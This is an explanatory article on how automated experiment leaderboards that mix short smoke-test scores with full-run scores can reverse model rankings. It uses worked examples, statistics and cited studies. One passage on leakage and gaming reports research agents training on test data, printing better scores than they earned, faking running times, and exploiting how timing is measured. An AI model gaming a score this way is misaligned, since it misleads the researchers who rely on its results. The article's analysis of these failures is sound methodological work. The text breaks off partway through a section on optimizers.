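# Smoke-test and full-run scores in automated experiment leaderboards: how mixing them reverses rankings, and how to keep them apart

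## What smoke tests, full runs and experiment leaderboards are

An automated experiment loop is a program that tries changes to a piece of code one after another and keeps those that improve a score. In machine learning, the code is usually a training script, which builds a model from data, and the score measures how well the model performs on data not used in training. Engineers automated the search for good numerical settings long before language models could write code, but the changes now often come from an autonomous research agent, an AI system that proposes, runs and selects experiments with little human input.

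An automated experiment loop needs a record of what it has tried, usually a table with one row per experiment and a column for the score. Any table that orders models, methods or experiments by score is a leaderboard, including a plain text file that an agent keeps for itself. Many loops use a short run, or smoke test, to check whether an idea is worth more computing time, and a longer full run to measure it properly. If both kinds of score go in one column, the table can rank a worse model above a better one. Research agents are prone to building such tables.

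### One turn of the loop

The best-known loop is Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), which gives an AI agent a working setup for training a small language model on a single GPU and lets it experiment overnight. The setup has three main files. `prepare.py` holds the data preparation and evaluation, which the agent must not change. `train.py` holds the model and training procedure, all of which the agent may change. `program.md` holds instructions to the agent in ordinary English, which the human edits.

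The only metric is validation bits per byte (`val_bpb`), the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text from outside its training data. Lower is better. Measuring per byte makes the score independent of how a model splits text into tokens, which allows a fair comparison between designs with different vocabularies.

A port of *autoresearch* to Apple computers describes the experiment loop. The agent first runs the script unchanged to get a baseline. It then edits `train.py` and commits the edit to Git, a version-control system, so it can undo it later. Training stops after five minutes, not counting startup, and the agent kills any run that passes ten minutes. It reads the score and adds a row to the file `results.tsv`. If it judges the change worth keeping, the commit stays and the next idea builds on it. Otherwise, the agent resets the code to its previous state.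 It then tries another change, under instructions never to stop and ask a human whether to continue. It runs about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight.

The incumbent is the candidate that currently counts as the best, and new candidates must beat it. The harness is the code and rules around an agent or model that launch runs, score them and store the results. In autoresearch, the harness is little more than the evaluation function, the five-minute limit and the instructions file.

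Autoresearch has no separate smoke test, because its experiments take so little compute that the agent can just run them. Loops whose runs take more compute put a check between the edit and the full run. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents on one task two tools that used no GPU time. One checked the syntax of the edited code, and the other estimated whether the result would fit a size limit. A third tool, `submit_trial`, did use GPU time, and each call wrote one row to the results table. Across three main runs, the agents submitted 1,197 trials and kept 45.

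### Why loops need smoke tests

A smoke test is a short run that shows whether the code works or whether an idea looks promising. A full run completes the protocol that the ranking is based on, so what counts as full depends on the leaderboard. Five minutes of training is a full run in autoresearch, although it is tiny by the standards of commercial models. Fortune (2026) quotes Karpathy suggesting that agents could work on any metric that has a stand-in requiring less compute, "such as training a smaller network". For someone who wants to know how well a large model will perform, the same five-minute score is only an early indication.

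The most obvious reason to run a smoke test before a full run is to catch crashes. In an account published by O'Reilly, an engineer ran autoresearch overnight on a rented GPU. Of 40 experiments, the agent kept nine and discarded 28, and three crashed. VentureBeat describes a user's overnight run on a Mac Mini in which 26 of 35 experiments failed or crashed. Such failures are tolerable when each experiment takes five minutes, but less so when a run takes hours.

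Some bugs don't cause a crash. In *VibeTraining-Bench*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave research agents eight GPUs and 16 or 24 hours per task to improve a smaller model. One agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, tried three times to continue training from a saved model, but each time it started from random weights because the file path was wrong. The last of these attempts solved 0 of 50 validation tasks. With the path corrected and the data and learning rate unchanged, the same design solved 12 of 50, the best result of that agent's run. Checking that the right weights had loaded would have taken almost no compute. In two case studies in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026), agents with knowledge of good modeling techniques never got to use them because repeated encounters with the same bugs used up their computing budget.

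A smoke test can pass for the wrong reason, though. Before the main experiment in *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), two agents tried out the apparatus for 65.5 hours. They exposed more than a dozen faults in which a sign of success was misleading, such as a simulation that exited normally after a fatal input error. The investigators made it a rule to judge success by what a run had produced. They had also committed in advance to excluding both agents from the analysis.

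A smoke test can check for bugs, which yields a pass or a fail, or judge a candidate's promise, which yields a number that a leaderboard can rank. *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents*, by Baskaran, Hebbar and colleagues, explains that agents use shorter training, smaller datasets and fewer steps because a loop considers far too many candidates to train each one in full. Agents often have to make this trade-off themselves. In *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for research agents, the agent decides how to divide one budget among generating data, training and evaluation.

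A short run's score has the same name and units as a full run's, and several recent projects explicitly keep the two apart. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tells agents that a smoke check "proves only that the code can begin; it is not performance evidence". *EnvOpt* (2026) tells its agents, "A number measured on a subset is not a result". *AgentTune* (2026) lists its three training smoke tests in a separate table, with a note that they are not competitive benchmark results. A code template in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) smoke-tests the training environment before building the agent, and stores the scores from the end of training under names that begin with `final_`.

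### How a run can be small

Fidelity is how closely a run matches the full protocol. A run can fall short of it in five ways, alone or together:

- **Fewer steps.** Training stops early. The Apple port's sample output shows 641 steps in its five minutes, and a one-minute trial on that machine would get through roughly 130.
- **Less data, or easier data.** For small computers Karpathy recommends TinyStories, a set of simple generated stories on which even very small models do reasonably well.
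- **A smaller model.** Autoresearch has a setting, `DEPTH`, that controls the size of the network. Karpathy suggests lowering it from 8 to 4 on weak hardware.
- **Fewer test items.** Another setting, `EVAL_TOKENS`, determines how much text goes into the validation score. In the software-repair task that Peng and colleagues set, one agent compared two versions of its system on 30 tasks, while another reported scores out of 150.
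- **Fewer seeds.** A seed is the number that fixes a run's randomness, such as the model's starting weights. Repeating a run on several seeds shows how much its score varies by chance.

The first three change the model, so the score is for a different model from the one a full run would have produced. Cutting test items or seeds doesn't change the training recipe, but it makes the measurement coarser. A single lucky success adds 3.3 percentage points to the score on 30 tasks and 0.7 on 150. In their case studies, Peng and colleagues give most validation scores as fractions, such as 55/150 or 12/50, so readers can see the size of the test, which a percentage alone would hide.

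### What an equal budget settles and what it leaves open

Autoresearch's protocol avoids mixing short and long runs by giving every run the same five minutes. Karpathy says one reason for this is that runs remain directly comparable whatever the agent changes, including model size, batch size or architecture. A larger, slower network completes fewer steps in that time, which hurts its score.

But the amount of training that fits into five minutes depends on the machine. Karpathy concedes that results do not carry over between computing platforms, and the hardware can also change which model scores best. According to the Apple port's instructions, four layers typically beat the default eight on Apple chips because the smaller network fits more training steps into the budget. An author at The New Guard ran 127 experiments on a laptop GPU and similarly concluded that only making the model faster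 helped. A table that combined runs from a laptop and a data-center GPU would be comparing different amounts of training, even though every run had the same time limit.

Runs of equal length can still use different data. The Apple port lets the agent switch datasets by editing a line in `train.py`. TinyStories is far more predictable than ordinary web text, so a model needs fewer bits per byte to encode it, and a TinyStories row would look much better than the others. None of the six columns in the results file records the dataset.

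Small differences in procedure also matter when the gains are small. In one task from Ning and colleagues' study, agents had to speed up a program that trains an image classifier. The program's published time was 27.3 seconds, but the same code took 26.356 seconds under the researchers' own timing protocol. The agents cut this to 25.146 seconds, which Ning and colleagues report as a 4.59% gain over their own timing. Measured against the published time, the gain would have been 7.9%, and over two fifths of that would have come from the change in timing protocol.

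Leaderboard rows with equal budgets are comparable at that budget, but their ranking may differ at another. Bespoke Labs built AutoResearchExam, a benchmark that follows AI models through 24 hours of machine-learning research, and found that the models' ranking changes with the length of the time window.

### A mixed leaderboard

Here is a results file in the style of autoresearch, with invented numbers:

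| commit | val_bpb | memory_gb | status | description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3f9c1a2 | 0.998 | 44.0 | keep | baseline |
| 8b07d4e | 0.993 | 44.2 | keep | raise learning rate |
| c51e9f0 | 0.981 | 44.1 | keep | add gate to attention output |
| e2a6b73 | 0.990 | 43.8 | discard | shorten warmup |

The third row is a smoke test. To save time, the agent scored that model on a twentieth of the validation text, and the slice happened to be easy. The other three rows are full runs, but no column records the difference. The agent kept the third change, which became the incumbent, and then discarded the fourth because its score of 0.990 didn't beat 0.981, although 0.990 was the best full-run score in the file. This is a mixed leaderboard, one that sorts runs of different fidelities as if they were alike.

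In the real file format, the agent records a crashed experiment's score as 0.000000. Since lower is better, a plain sort would put every crash at the top, but the `status` column prevents this by marking the row `crash`. The format has no such mark for a small run that finished. In the Apple port, the training script saves each run's number of steps, training time and amount of text in a separate file, but the agent copies only the score, memory and speed into the table.

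Nothing in this process raises an error. The engineer in the O'Reilly account had a similar problem. A linter, a tool that tidies code automatically, kept changing one learning-rate setting from 0.5 to 0.3 after the agent had saved the file and before the run began. The agent checked its edits in Git and never saw the change. About four hours of experiments produced plausible numbers and no alert. Each run still got five minutes, so the fidelities had not changed, but rows from before and after the linter's change looked the same even though they came from different conditions.

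### Leakage, gaming and chance

A surprising score at the top of a table may have another cause, and the repair depends on which one it is.

Leakage means that the test answers were used in training. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, PostTrainBench, whose creators caught research agents training on test data. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), the test file contains the correct labels because the scoring script needs them, but the instructions forbid the agent to use them. A full rerun of a leaky candidate reproduces the inflated score because the candidate still trains on the answers, whereas a full rerun of the third row in the table above would replace a misleading score with a sound one.

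An agent games a score when it raises the number without doing what the number is meant to measure. Ning and colleagues describe programs that print a better score than they earned or report a false running time, and they keep all measurement outside the code that agents can edit. AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and Automated Experimentation* describes GPU programs that seemed fast because they stored earlier outputs or exploited details of how they were timed. Test data can also contain shortcuts. Anthropic balanced the true and false labels at every difficulty level in a set of coding questions, so that a model could not guess the label from the difficulty. A leaderboard that mixes smoke tests and full runs can mislead without any gaming, even when each score accurately measures its run and the agent did not intend to deceive anyone.

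Chance variation is harder to separate from the effect of mixing smoke tests with full runs, because it is larger in small runs but affects full runs too. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* reports scores for the research agent AIDE with and without a debugging helper, on several seeds. In one prediction contest, where lower is better, AIDE without the helper scored between 0.3786 and 0.3870 on eight seeds and 0.4868 on another. The first seed favored the version without the helper, and the third favored the version with it. Running more seeds reduces this uncertainty, but it doesn't fix a leaderboard that mixes smoke tests with full runs, because averaging ten one-minute runs only gives a more precise estimate of how the model does after one minute.

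## How a mixed table reverses a ranking

Suppose model A beats model B when both complete the full protocol, but a table lists B first. A little algebra shows when this can happen. Any recorded score is the sum of three parts:

recorded score = full-run quality + shift + noise

Full-run quality, *q*, is the average score the model would get over many full runs. The shift, *d*, is the average score at a given fidelity minus *q*, so it is zero for full runs. Noise, *e*, is the random part of a single run's score, which comes from the run's seed or its sample of test items and averages to zero over many runs.

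When higher scores are better, the table lists B above A if *q*(B) + *d*(B) + *e*(B) is greater than *q*(A) + *d*(A) + *e*(A). Rearranging gives the condition for an inversion:

*d*(B) − *d*(A) + *e*(B) − *e*(A) > *q*(A) − *q*(B)

The right side is A's true lead, and the left side is the advantage B gets from differences in fidelity and luck. For loss, cost and other scores where lower is better, the inequality reverses.

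With noise set aside, two full runs always rank two models correctly, because neither score is shifted. Two smoke tests may not. Lee, Jeong and Kang (2026) found in *PhysicsBench* that the best model changed with the amount of training data in six of seven engineering tasks. But even if smoke tests always ranked models correctly against one another, a smoke test and a full run could still put two models in the wrong order, because only the smoke score is shifted. The order reverses when the smoke test lowers the better model's score, or raises the worse model's score, by more than the better model's true lead.

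### Short training sinks a good model

Model A scores 0.61 in a smoke test and 0.82 in a full run. Model B scores 0.58 and 0.79, so A leads by 0.03 at either fidelity. The table, however, lists A's smoke-test score of 0.61 and B's full-run score of 0.79, so B appears to lead by 0.18. The shift of −0.21 is much larger in magnitude than A's true lead of 0.03, so the condition for a reversal holds.

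Noise hardly ever restores the correct order of such a pair. Suppose the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.05. A would rank ahead again only if chance shifted the difference by at least 3.6 standard deviations in its favor, which happens in about one in 6,000 comparisons.

Even when a mixed table ranks two models correctly, it badly misstates the gap between them. With the roles swapped, the table would hold A's full score of 0.82 and B's smoke score of 0.58, so A would appear to lead by 0.24 when its real lead is 0.03.

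A shift in score can reverse the ranking of two models if it exceeds the gap between them, and the gaps near the top of a leaderboard are small. In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) ran four open forecasting models with the amount of past data given in their documentation, and again with only 512 time steps. The shorter history raised the error of two models by 15.3%. The top ten of GIFT-Eval, the public leaderboard that supplied the test data, spans 11.8%. The two estimates are rough, with intervals that start near 4%, but even 4% is a large part of that spread. None of the leaderboards they examined records how much history a model received.

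The number of attempts per task can have a similar effect. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) compares two ways of scoring tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Counting a task as solved when any of four attempts succeeds raises scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points over a single attempt. A smoke test that made one attempt per task to save money would score that much lower than a full run that counted a success in any of four.

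### How many pairs go wrong

A table of 20 models contains 190 pairs. If four of the models have only smoke scores, 120 pairs compare two full runs, 6 compare two smoke tests, and 4 × 16 = 64 are mixed. The 126 unmixed pairs are all in the right order. If the shift is so large that all four smoke scores fall below every full-run score, the table reverses each mixed pair in which the smoke-tested model is better. When smoke status is unrelated to quality, that is about half of the mixed pairs, or about 32 inversions.

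Kendall's tau puts such a count on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the number of pairs that two rankings order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, opposite rankings have a tau of −1, and a tau of 0 means that the rankings agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. Here tau is (158 − 32) / 190, or about 0.66.

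For *k* smoke tests among *n* rows, the expected value under the same assumptions is

tau = 1 − 2*k*(*n* − *k*) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

One smoke test among 20 rows gives a tau of 0.90. Ten give 0.47, the lowest value for a table of this size. With more than ten, tau rises again because the number of mixed pairs, *k*(*n* − *k*), falls.

Tau weighs every pair equally, so a tolerable-looking value of 0.66 can still come with the wrong model in the first row, which is the row most leaderboard users mainly care about. The best of the 20 models has a one in five chance of being among the four smoke tests, and if it is, the table ranks it 17th.

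The number of inversions can vary widely around the average of 32. If the four smoke-tested models are the worst four, the table has no inversions. If they are the best four, all 64 mixed pairs are in the wrong order and tau drops to 0.33. Loops that promote promising candidates to full runs tend to produce few inversions, because the models left with only smoke-test scores are mostly weak. A loop that runs out of compute tends to produce more, because the ideas still waiting for a full run are its newest and build on all its earlier results.

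### The luckiest of many small tests

Chance can also lift a smoke test above a better full run. Take 20 candidates that would all score exactly 0.70 in full, so that there is no order among them for the smoke tests to get wrong. Each answers its own random sample of 32 test items. The standard deviation of such a score is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 32), or 0.081. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is 0.70 + 1.87 × 0.081 = 0.85. (The normal curve is an approximation. Exact counting gives 27 items out of 32, or 0.84.)

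If a model that scored 0.78 in a full run on a large test is added to the table, it will almost never rank first, even though it is eight points better than any of the 20 candidates. One candidate picked in advance has only a 21% chance of beating 0.78, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 99%. The expected best score reaches 0.78 with just four candidates. With 20, each would have to answer about 115 items to bring the expected best score down to 0.78.

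In this example the shift is zero, and each of the 20 scores is individually a fair estimate. The error comes from sorting, because a row reaches the top partly through luck, which also inflates its score. This is called the winner's curse. Thaler (1988) traces the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. Their 1971 article *Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations*, which AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* calls the seminal paper, dealt with auctions for drilling rights. Even if companies' estimates of a tract's value are right on average, the highest bidder has usually guessed too high, so it overpays. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the same effect outside auctions, when an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the highest.

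The curse affects full runs too. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied the scores of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. They estimate that selection inflated the two tied leaders' scores of 79.2% by 0.9 percentage points, more than the 0.8 points by which the median new record in 2025 beat the previous one. They also prove that, among models of nearly equal ability, the inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. Other things being equal, a 32-item test therefore has about four times the inflation of a 500-item one.

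This makes the curse worse in a mixed leaderboard. If every row has the same number of test items, all candidates have about the same chance of a lucky score. If some rows have 32 items and others 500, the extreme scores come mostly from the small tests, which tend to land at the top and bottom of the table. The *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* page of lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for testing language models, has an example in which the `--limit` option cuts a task to 10 items. It says that such results are not comparable to full evaluations and that nobody should report them as benchmark scores. With 10 items each, the best of the 20 equal candidates would score 0.94 on average.

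The inflation in a real loop can be just as large. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small selection set, which stayed the same in every round. Hu and Tang then scored the results on 600 items not used for selection. With 16 selection items, the loop's final score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points too high. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points too high. If a leaderboard listed one of the 16-item scores next to a full-run score, the inflation would be larger than most gaps between competing models.

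Noise can lead to a harmful change being accepted even when the loop tests one idea at a time. Hu and Tang work out the case of a change that lowers true performance by one standard deviation of the noise. Suppose that is 8 points. The loop accepts the change only if noise raises the measured score by more than 8 points, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases the noise adds about 12 points on average, so the log shows an average gain of about 4 points for a change that lowers performance by 8.

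A leader with an inflated score also keeps out better candidates, as in the earlier results file with the easy slice of validation text. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, and their data are consistent with it, although they did not isolate it as a cause. Among the 20 candidates here, a full run would have to score 0.86 to displace a candidate that scored 0.85 by luck but whose real quality is 0.70.

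### A smoke test on easy items

A smoke test can use the finished model and still carry a shift, if its test items are easier or harder than those of the full protocol. Suppose half the full test is easy and half is hard:

| Model | Easy items | Hard items | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

B is better on both kinds of item, so a smoke test with only easy items ranks the two correctly, with B at 0.90 and A at 0.80. But if the table lists A's easy-only score of 0.80 beside B's full score of 0.70, A comes first. Using only easy items raises A's score by 0.20, which is twice B's true lead.

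The ranking can reverse even when some of the smoke test's items are hard. A's score rises by 0.04 for every tenth of the test that is easy, from 0.40 with no easy items to 0.80 with only easy items, so it passes 0.70 once more than three quarters of the items are easy. This can happen by accident, for example if a file lists its items from easiest to hardest and the smoke test takes the first few. A smoke test of only hard items would instead lower B's score to 0.50, below A's full score of 0.60.

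This reversal is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which one option is better within every group but worse in the total because the totals mix the groups in different proportions. Huang's method for comparing agents deals with this by first checking whether both agents have results on every kind of item the comparison is supposed to cover. A has no results on hard items, so Huang would label a claim about the full test "unsupported". The data do support the claim that B is better on easy items.

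Huang also calculates how far the mix of tasks would have to change, for both agents at once, before the leader lost its lead. B would keep its lead over A on any mix given to both, since it leads on every kind of item. A mixed table still reverses their ranking because it compares scores from different mixes.

Standard leaderboards do not prevent this. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that they rank systems by plain average accuracy, possibly over different task sets.

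Random sampling removes the systematic part of this error, but the sample may still be easy or hard by chance. If all the smoke tests share one sample, their scores shift up or down together. This shift largely cancels when they are ranked against one another, so the smoke tests can look consistent. It remains when they are compared with a full run on different items, and adding more candidates or seeds on the same sample will not reveal it.

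### One smoke row can reorder two full runs

A smoke-test row can also reverse the ranking of two full runs if the leaderboard rescales each metric based on the rows in the table and then combines the metrics.

The usual method is min-max scaling. For each metric, the worst value in the table becomes 0, the best becomes 1, and the rest fall in between in proportion. The leaderboard then averages the rescaled values. Here are three full runs with two metrics, both better when higher:

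| Model | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 1 rescaled | Metric 2 rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A leads. Now someone adds D, a smoke test that scored 0.10 and 0.60:

| Model | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 1 rescaled | Metric 2 rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
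| B | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| D (smoke) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

B has overtaken A, though nobody reran either of them. D is last, so a reader would have little reason to suspect it.

Adding D reduces the weight of metric 1. Min-max scaling divides each difference on a metric by the range of that metric's values in the table. A leads B by 0.10 on metric 1. With three rows, the range is 0.20, so the rescaled lead is 0.50. D widens the range to 0.80, which reduces the rescaled lead to 0.125. B's lead of 0.05 on metric 2 rescales to 0.33 in both tables. The two rescaled leads are equal when the range of metric 1 is 0.30, so any added row that scores below 0.60 on metric 1 and within the existing range on metric 2 puts B ahead.

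Researchers who study decisions with several criteria have known this kind of problem for decades as rank reversal. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) credits Belton and Gear with starting its systematic study. They showed that in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a popular method, adding an option that is worse than an existing one, or nearly a copy of it, can change the order of the others. Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, tests a different ranking method using min-max scaling and identifies the rescaling as the reason that changing the set of options reorders those that remain.

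A smoke test is a weak justification for reversing a ranking. D's score of 0.10 mostly reflects how briefly it trained, which has no bearing on how much metric 1 should count when choosing between A and B. Saaty and Vargas argued that rank reversal is not always a fault, because a change in the options can legitimately change the context of a decision. For example, if a new car comes on the market with a far longer range than any other, a buyer might reasonably reconsider how much range matters.

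*TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents on data science tasks, min-max scales scores separately for each combination of competition and time budget, so the best model in each gets 1.0 and the worst gets 0.0. Scaling each budget separately prevents a short run from stretching the scale for longer ones. But a single very poor score from an unlabeled smoke test within a budget would still squeeze all the others toward 1.

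Rankings on leaderboards that average each model's rank across many tests also depend on which other entries are included. Sikder and Pillutla replayed the history of four forecasting leaderboards and found that new entries had reversed the order of 43 top-ten pairs in which neither entry had changed.

Fixed reference points avoid the problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes rescaling each benchmark so that chosen lower and upper reference scores map to 0 and 1, and letting results fall outside that range. With references of 0.50 and 1.00 for both metrics, A would average 0.50 and B 0.45. D would get −0.30 without changing the other two averages. The choice of references still determines how much each metric counts, so the report adds that averages are directly comparable only if they use the same references.

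### Keeping the best score or the latest

A candidate that passes its smoke test and goes on to a full run has two scores. If the table has one row per model, it needs a rule for which score to keep.

The "keep the best score" rule corrects a smoke score that is too low, but not one that is too high. The model that scored 0.61 after short training and 0.82 in full is listed at 0.82. In the example with easy and hard items, A scored 0.80 on the easy ones and 0.60 on the full test, so the table still shows 0.80 after A's full run.

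Keeping the higher score adds an upward bias even if neither score is biased. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 0.70, a very precise full-run score and one smoke test on 32 items. The rule ignores the smoke-test score when it is lower, but half the time it is higher and replaces the more precise full-run score. This raises the row's score by about three points on average, and each further smoke test increases the expected gain.

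The rule "keep the latest score" ranks models correctly as long as each model's full run comes last. The full run often does come last, but engineers also repeat smoke tests on finished models, for example to check that everything still works after a software update. Such a check would replace the best model's full-run score of 0.82 with a smoke-test score of 0.61, putting it behind a rival at 0.79.

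Common tools have a default for this choice. W&B's *Log summary metrics*, a page in the experiment-tracking service's manual, explains that a run's summary takes the last value logged for each metric unless the user chooses another rule, such as the minimum, maximum or mean. So if a script logs a smoke test and a full run under one run name, the summary shows whichever came second. Ray, a library for launching and comparing trials, has a function that finds the best trial, by default using the score at each trial's final step. If some trials stopped early, the function compares a short run's last score with a long run's. With the "all" setting, it looks for the best score at any step, which is the "keep the best" rule.

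*TML-Bench* states that its main leaderboard takes the best rescaled score from three time budgets for each model and competition. A model that comes first at the shortest budget therefore gets the same 1.0 as one that comes first at the longest, even if its predictions were less accurate. This rule reasonably rewards agents that do well at some budget, but it doesn't show which agent makes the best predictions when given the most time. The benchmark also reports a ranking based on 1,200-second runs alone.

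Merging column by column can also create a result that no run produced. Suppose a table keeps the highest accuracy and the lowest cost for each model. A model that scored 0.61 for $2 in a smoke test and 0.82 for $40 in a full run then appears as 0.82 for $2. That row will beat nearly every row taken from a single run on both accuracy and cost.

### Which way the error runs

Whether a smoke-test row moves up or down the ranking depends on the metric as well as on the cause. Shorter training usually gives worse accuracy and loss than a full run would, but it makes total cost and total running time look better because the run stopped early.

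| Cause | Accuracy (higher is better) | Loss (lower is better) | Cost and running time (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter training | Too low, so the smoke row sinks | Too high, so it sinks | Totals too low, so it rises |
| Luckiest of many small tests | Too high, so it rises | Too low, so it rises | Too low if timings or prices vary, so it rises |
| Easier test items | Too high, so it rises | Too low, so it rises | Usually too low, so it rises |
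| Min-max scaling with an extreme smoke row | Accuracy counts for less among the full runs | Loss counts for less | Cost or time counts for less |
| Keep the best score | Keeps smoke scores that are too high | Keeps smoke scores that are too low | Keeps the smoke test's total |
| Keep the latest score | Wrong if a smoke test came last, in the direction its cause dictates | Same as for accuracy | Smoke total too low if it came last |

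The third row reverses if the test items are harder. The entry for loss under shorter training is for loss on unseen data. Training loss can move in the opposite direction when a smoke test uses a tiny dataset, because the model may memorize the data and reach a loss close to zero.

Several causes often affect the score in a single row. If short training lowers a score by 0.21 and lucky test items raise it by 0.15, the recorded value is only 0.06 below the model's full-run quality. It will look like a full-run score, whereas the 0.61 in the first example might at least make someone suspicious.

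Dividing cost and time by the number of steps or items doesn't always make smoke tests and full runs comparable. Suppose a program needs 60 seconds to start and half a second for each training step. A 100-step smoke test takes 110 seconds, or 1.1 seconds per step. A full run of 10,000 steps takes 5,060 seconds, or 0.51 seconds per step. The smoke test looks far too fast in a ranking by total time, but switching to time per step makes the program look about half as fast as it does in the full run.

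Smoke tests gain the most when a leaderboard ranks runs by the ratio of quality to cost. The smoke test that scored 0.61 for $2 gets 0.305 points of accuracy per dollar, while the full run of the same model, which scored 0.82 for $40, gets about 0.02. Sorting by accuracy per dollar would put almost any smoke test in first place, because halving the training nearly halves the cost but usually lowers accuracy by much less than half.

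## How well short runs predict the full-run order

A leaderboard that contains only smoke tests, all of the same length and on the same test items, can still rank candidates in the wrong order. Any shift that the rows share cancels when a reader compares two of them, but candidates differ in how much they gain from the rest of their training. In the earlier example of short training, both models lost 0.21. If the worse one had lost only 0.15, the better model's lead of 0.03 would have become a deficit of 0.03.

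The published evidence on how often this happens points both ways. Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things as a short run.

### Crossing learning curves

A learning curve plots a model's score against the amount of training. Take three invented models whose validation loss (lower is better) follows a simple formula, with *t* in thousands of steps:

- A: 3.0 + 1.2/√*t*
- B: 3.2 + 0.6/√*t*
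- C: 3.5 + 1.2/√*t*

| Steps | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.20 | 3.80 | 4.70 |
| 4,000 | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.10 |
| 9,000 | 3.40 | 3.40 | 3.90 |
| 36,000 (full run) | 3.20 | 3.30 | 3.70 |

The first number in each formula is the loss that the model would approach with unlimited training. A has the lowest limit, but it starts further above its limit than B does. Their curves cross at 9,000 steps, and every shorter smoke test ranks B first. Even a large early lead can reverse. B leads by 0.40 at 1,000 steps, which is four times A's lead in the full run.

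C's curve never meets the other two, so a smoke test of any length correctly puts C last. (A mixed table could still misplace it, since C's full-run loss of 3.70 beats B's 1,000-step loss of 3.80.)

Learning curves can cross because of regularization, which restrains a model so that it doesn't simply memorize its training data. As Wistuba, Kadra and Grabocka noted in *Supervising the Multi-Fidelity Race of Hyperparameter Configurations* (2022), a well-regularized network improves more slowly over its first few epochs (passes through the data) but typically finishes ahead of an unregularized one. Changes whose benefits appear late in training therefore tend to score worse in a short run.

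### The learning-rate schedule

Some crossings come from the way a run ends. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. Most runs raise it during a brief warmup and lower it towards the end. Under the common cosine schedule, leaving out the warmup and taking the final rate as zero,

rate at step *t* = ½ × peak rate × (1 + cos(π*t*/*T*))

where *T* is the planned length of the run. As Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, points out, the planned endpoint affects every step. In a run planned for 10,000 steps, the rate at step 1,000 is still 98% of its peak. In a run planned for 1,000 steps, it has reached zero. A table could list both as 1,000-step results.

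The difference matters because loss falls as the learning rate comes down. Xu describes the usual picture of training as following a river valley. A high rate makes good progress along the valley floor but keeps bouncing the model between the walls, and a lower rate lets it settle. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports that loss drops smoothly during the cooldown, the final stretch of training when the rate is lowered, with a similar boost on downstream benchmarks.

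A loss measured in the middle of a run doesn't include that gain, so it isn't directly comparable to a final loss. Suppose a cooldown lowers the loss by 0.15. A 10,000-step run has a loss of 3.50 at step 5,000, while a separate 4,000-step run finishes its cooldown at 3.40. The second run looks better, but the first would have reached 3.35 with a cooldown from that point.

The opposite mistake is to extend a finished smoke test into a full run. According to *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025), runs that resume after a cosine schedule has ended do worse than runs whose schedule had the right length from the start. A candidate extended this way gets a full-run score that is too low.

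One remedy is to hold the learning rate constant for most of the run and add a separate decay whenever a score is needed. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) used this method because its token budget might change and it had to compare checkpoints at several scales. Each run warmed up for 2,000 steps and then held its rate, so checkpoints at different budgets shared the same warmup and constant stretch and could be compared. In initial tests on a small stand-in model, a 20,000-step decay gave a lower final loss than the cosine schedule at the 100,000-step scale. At 500,000 steps, long decays also did better on Japanese and English benchmarks. Xu notes, however, that the best peak rate can still depend on how many tokens the run will process.

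### Optimizers that change places

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into weight updates, and the standard one for language models is AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Training runs in the main comparison used one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of text, which is about 20 tokens per parameter.

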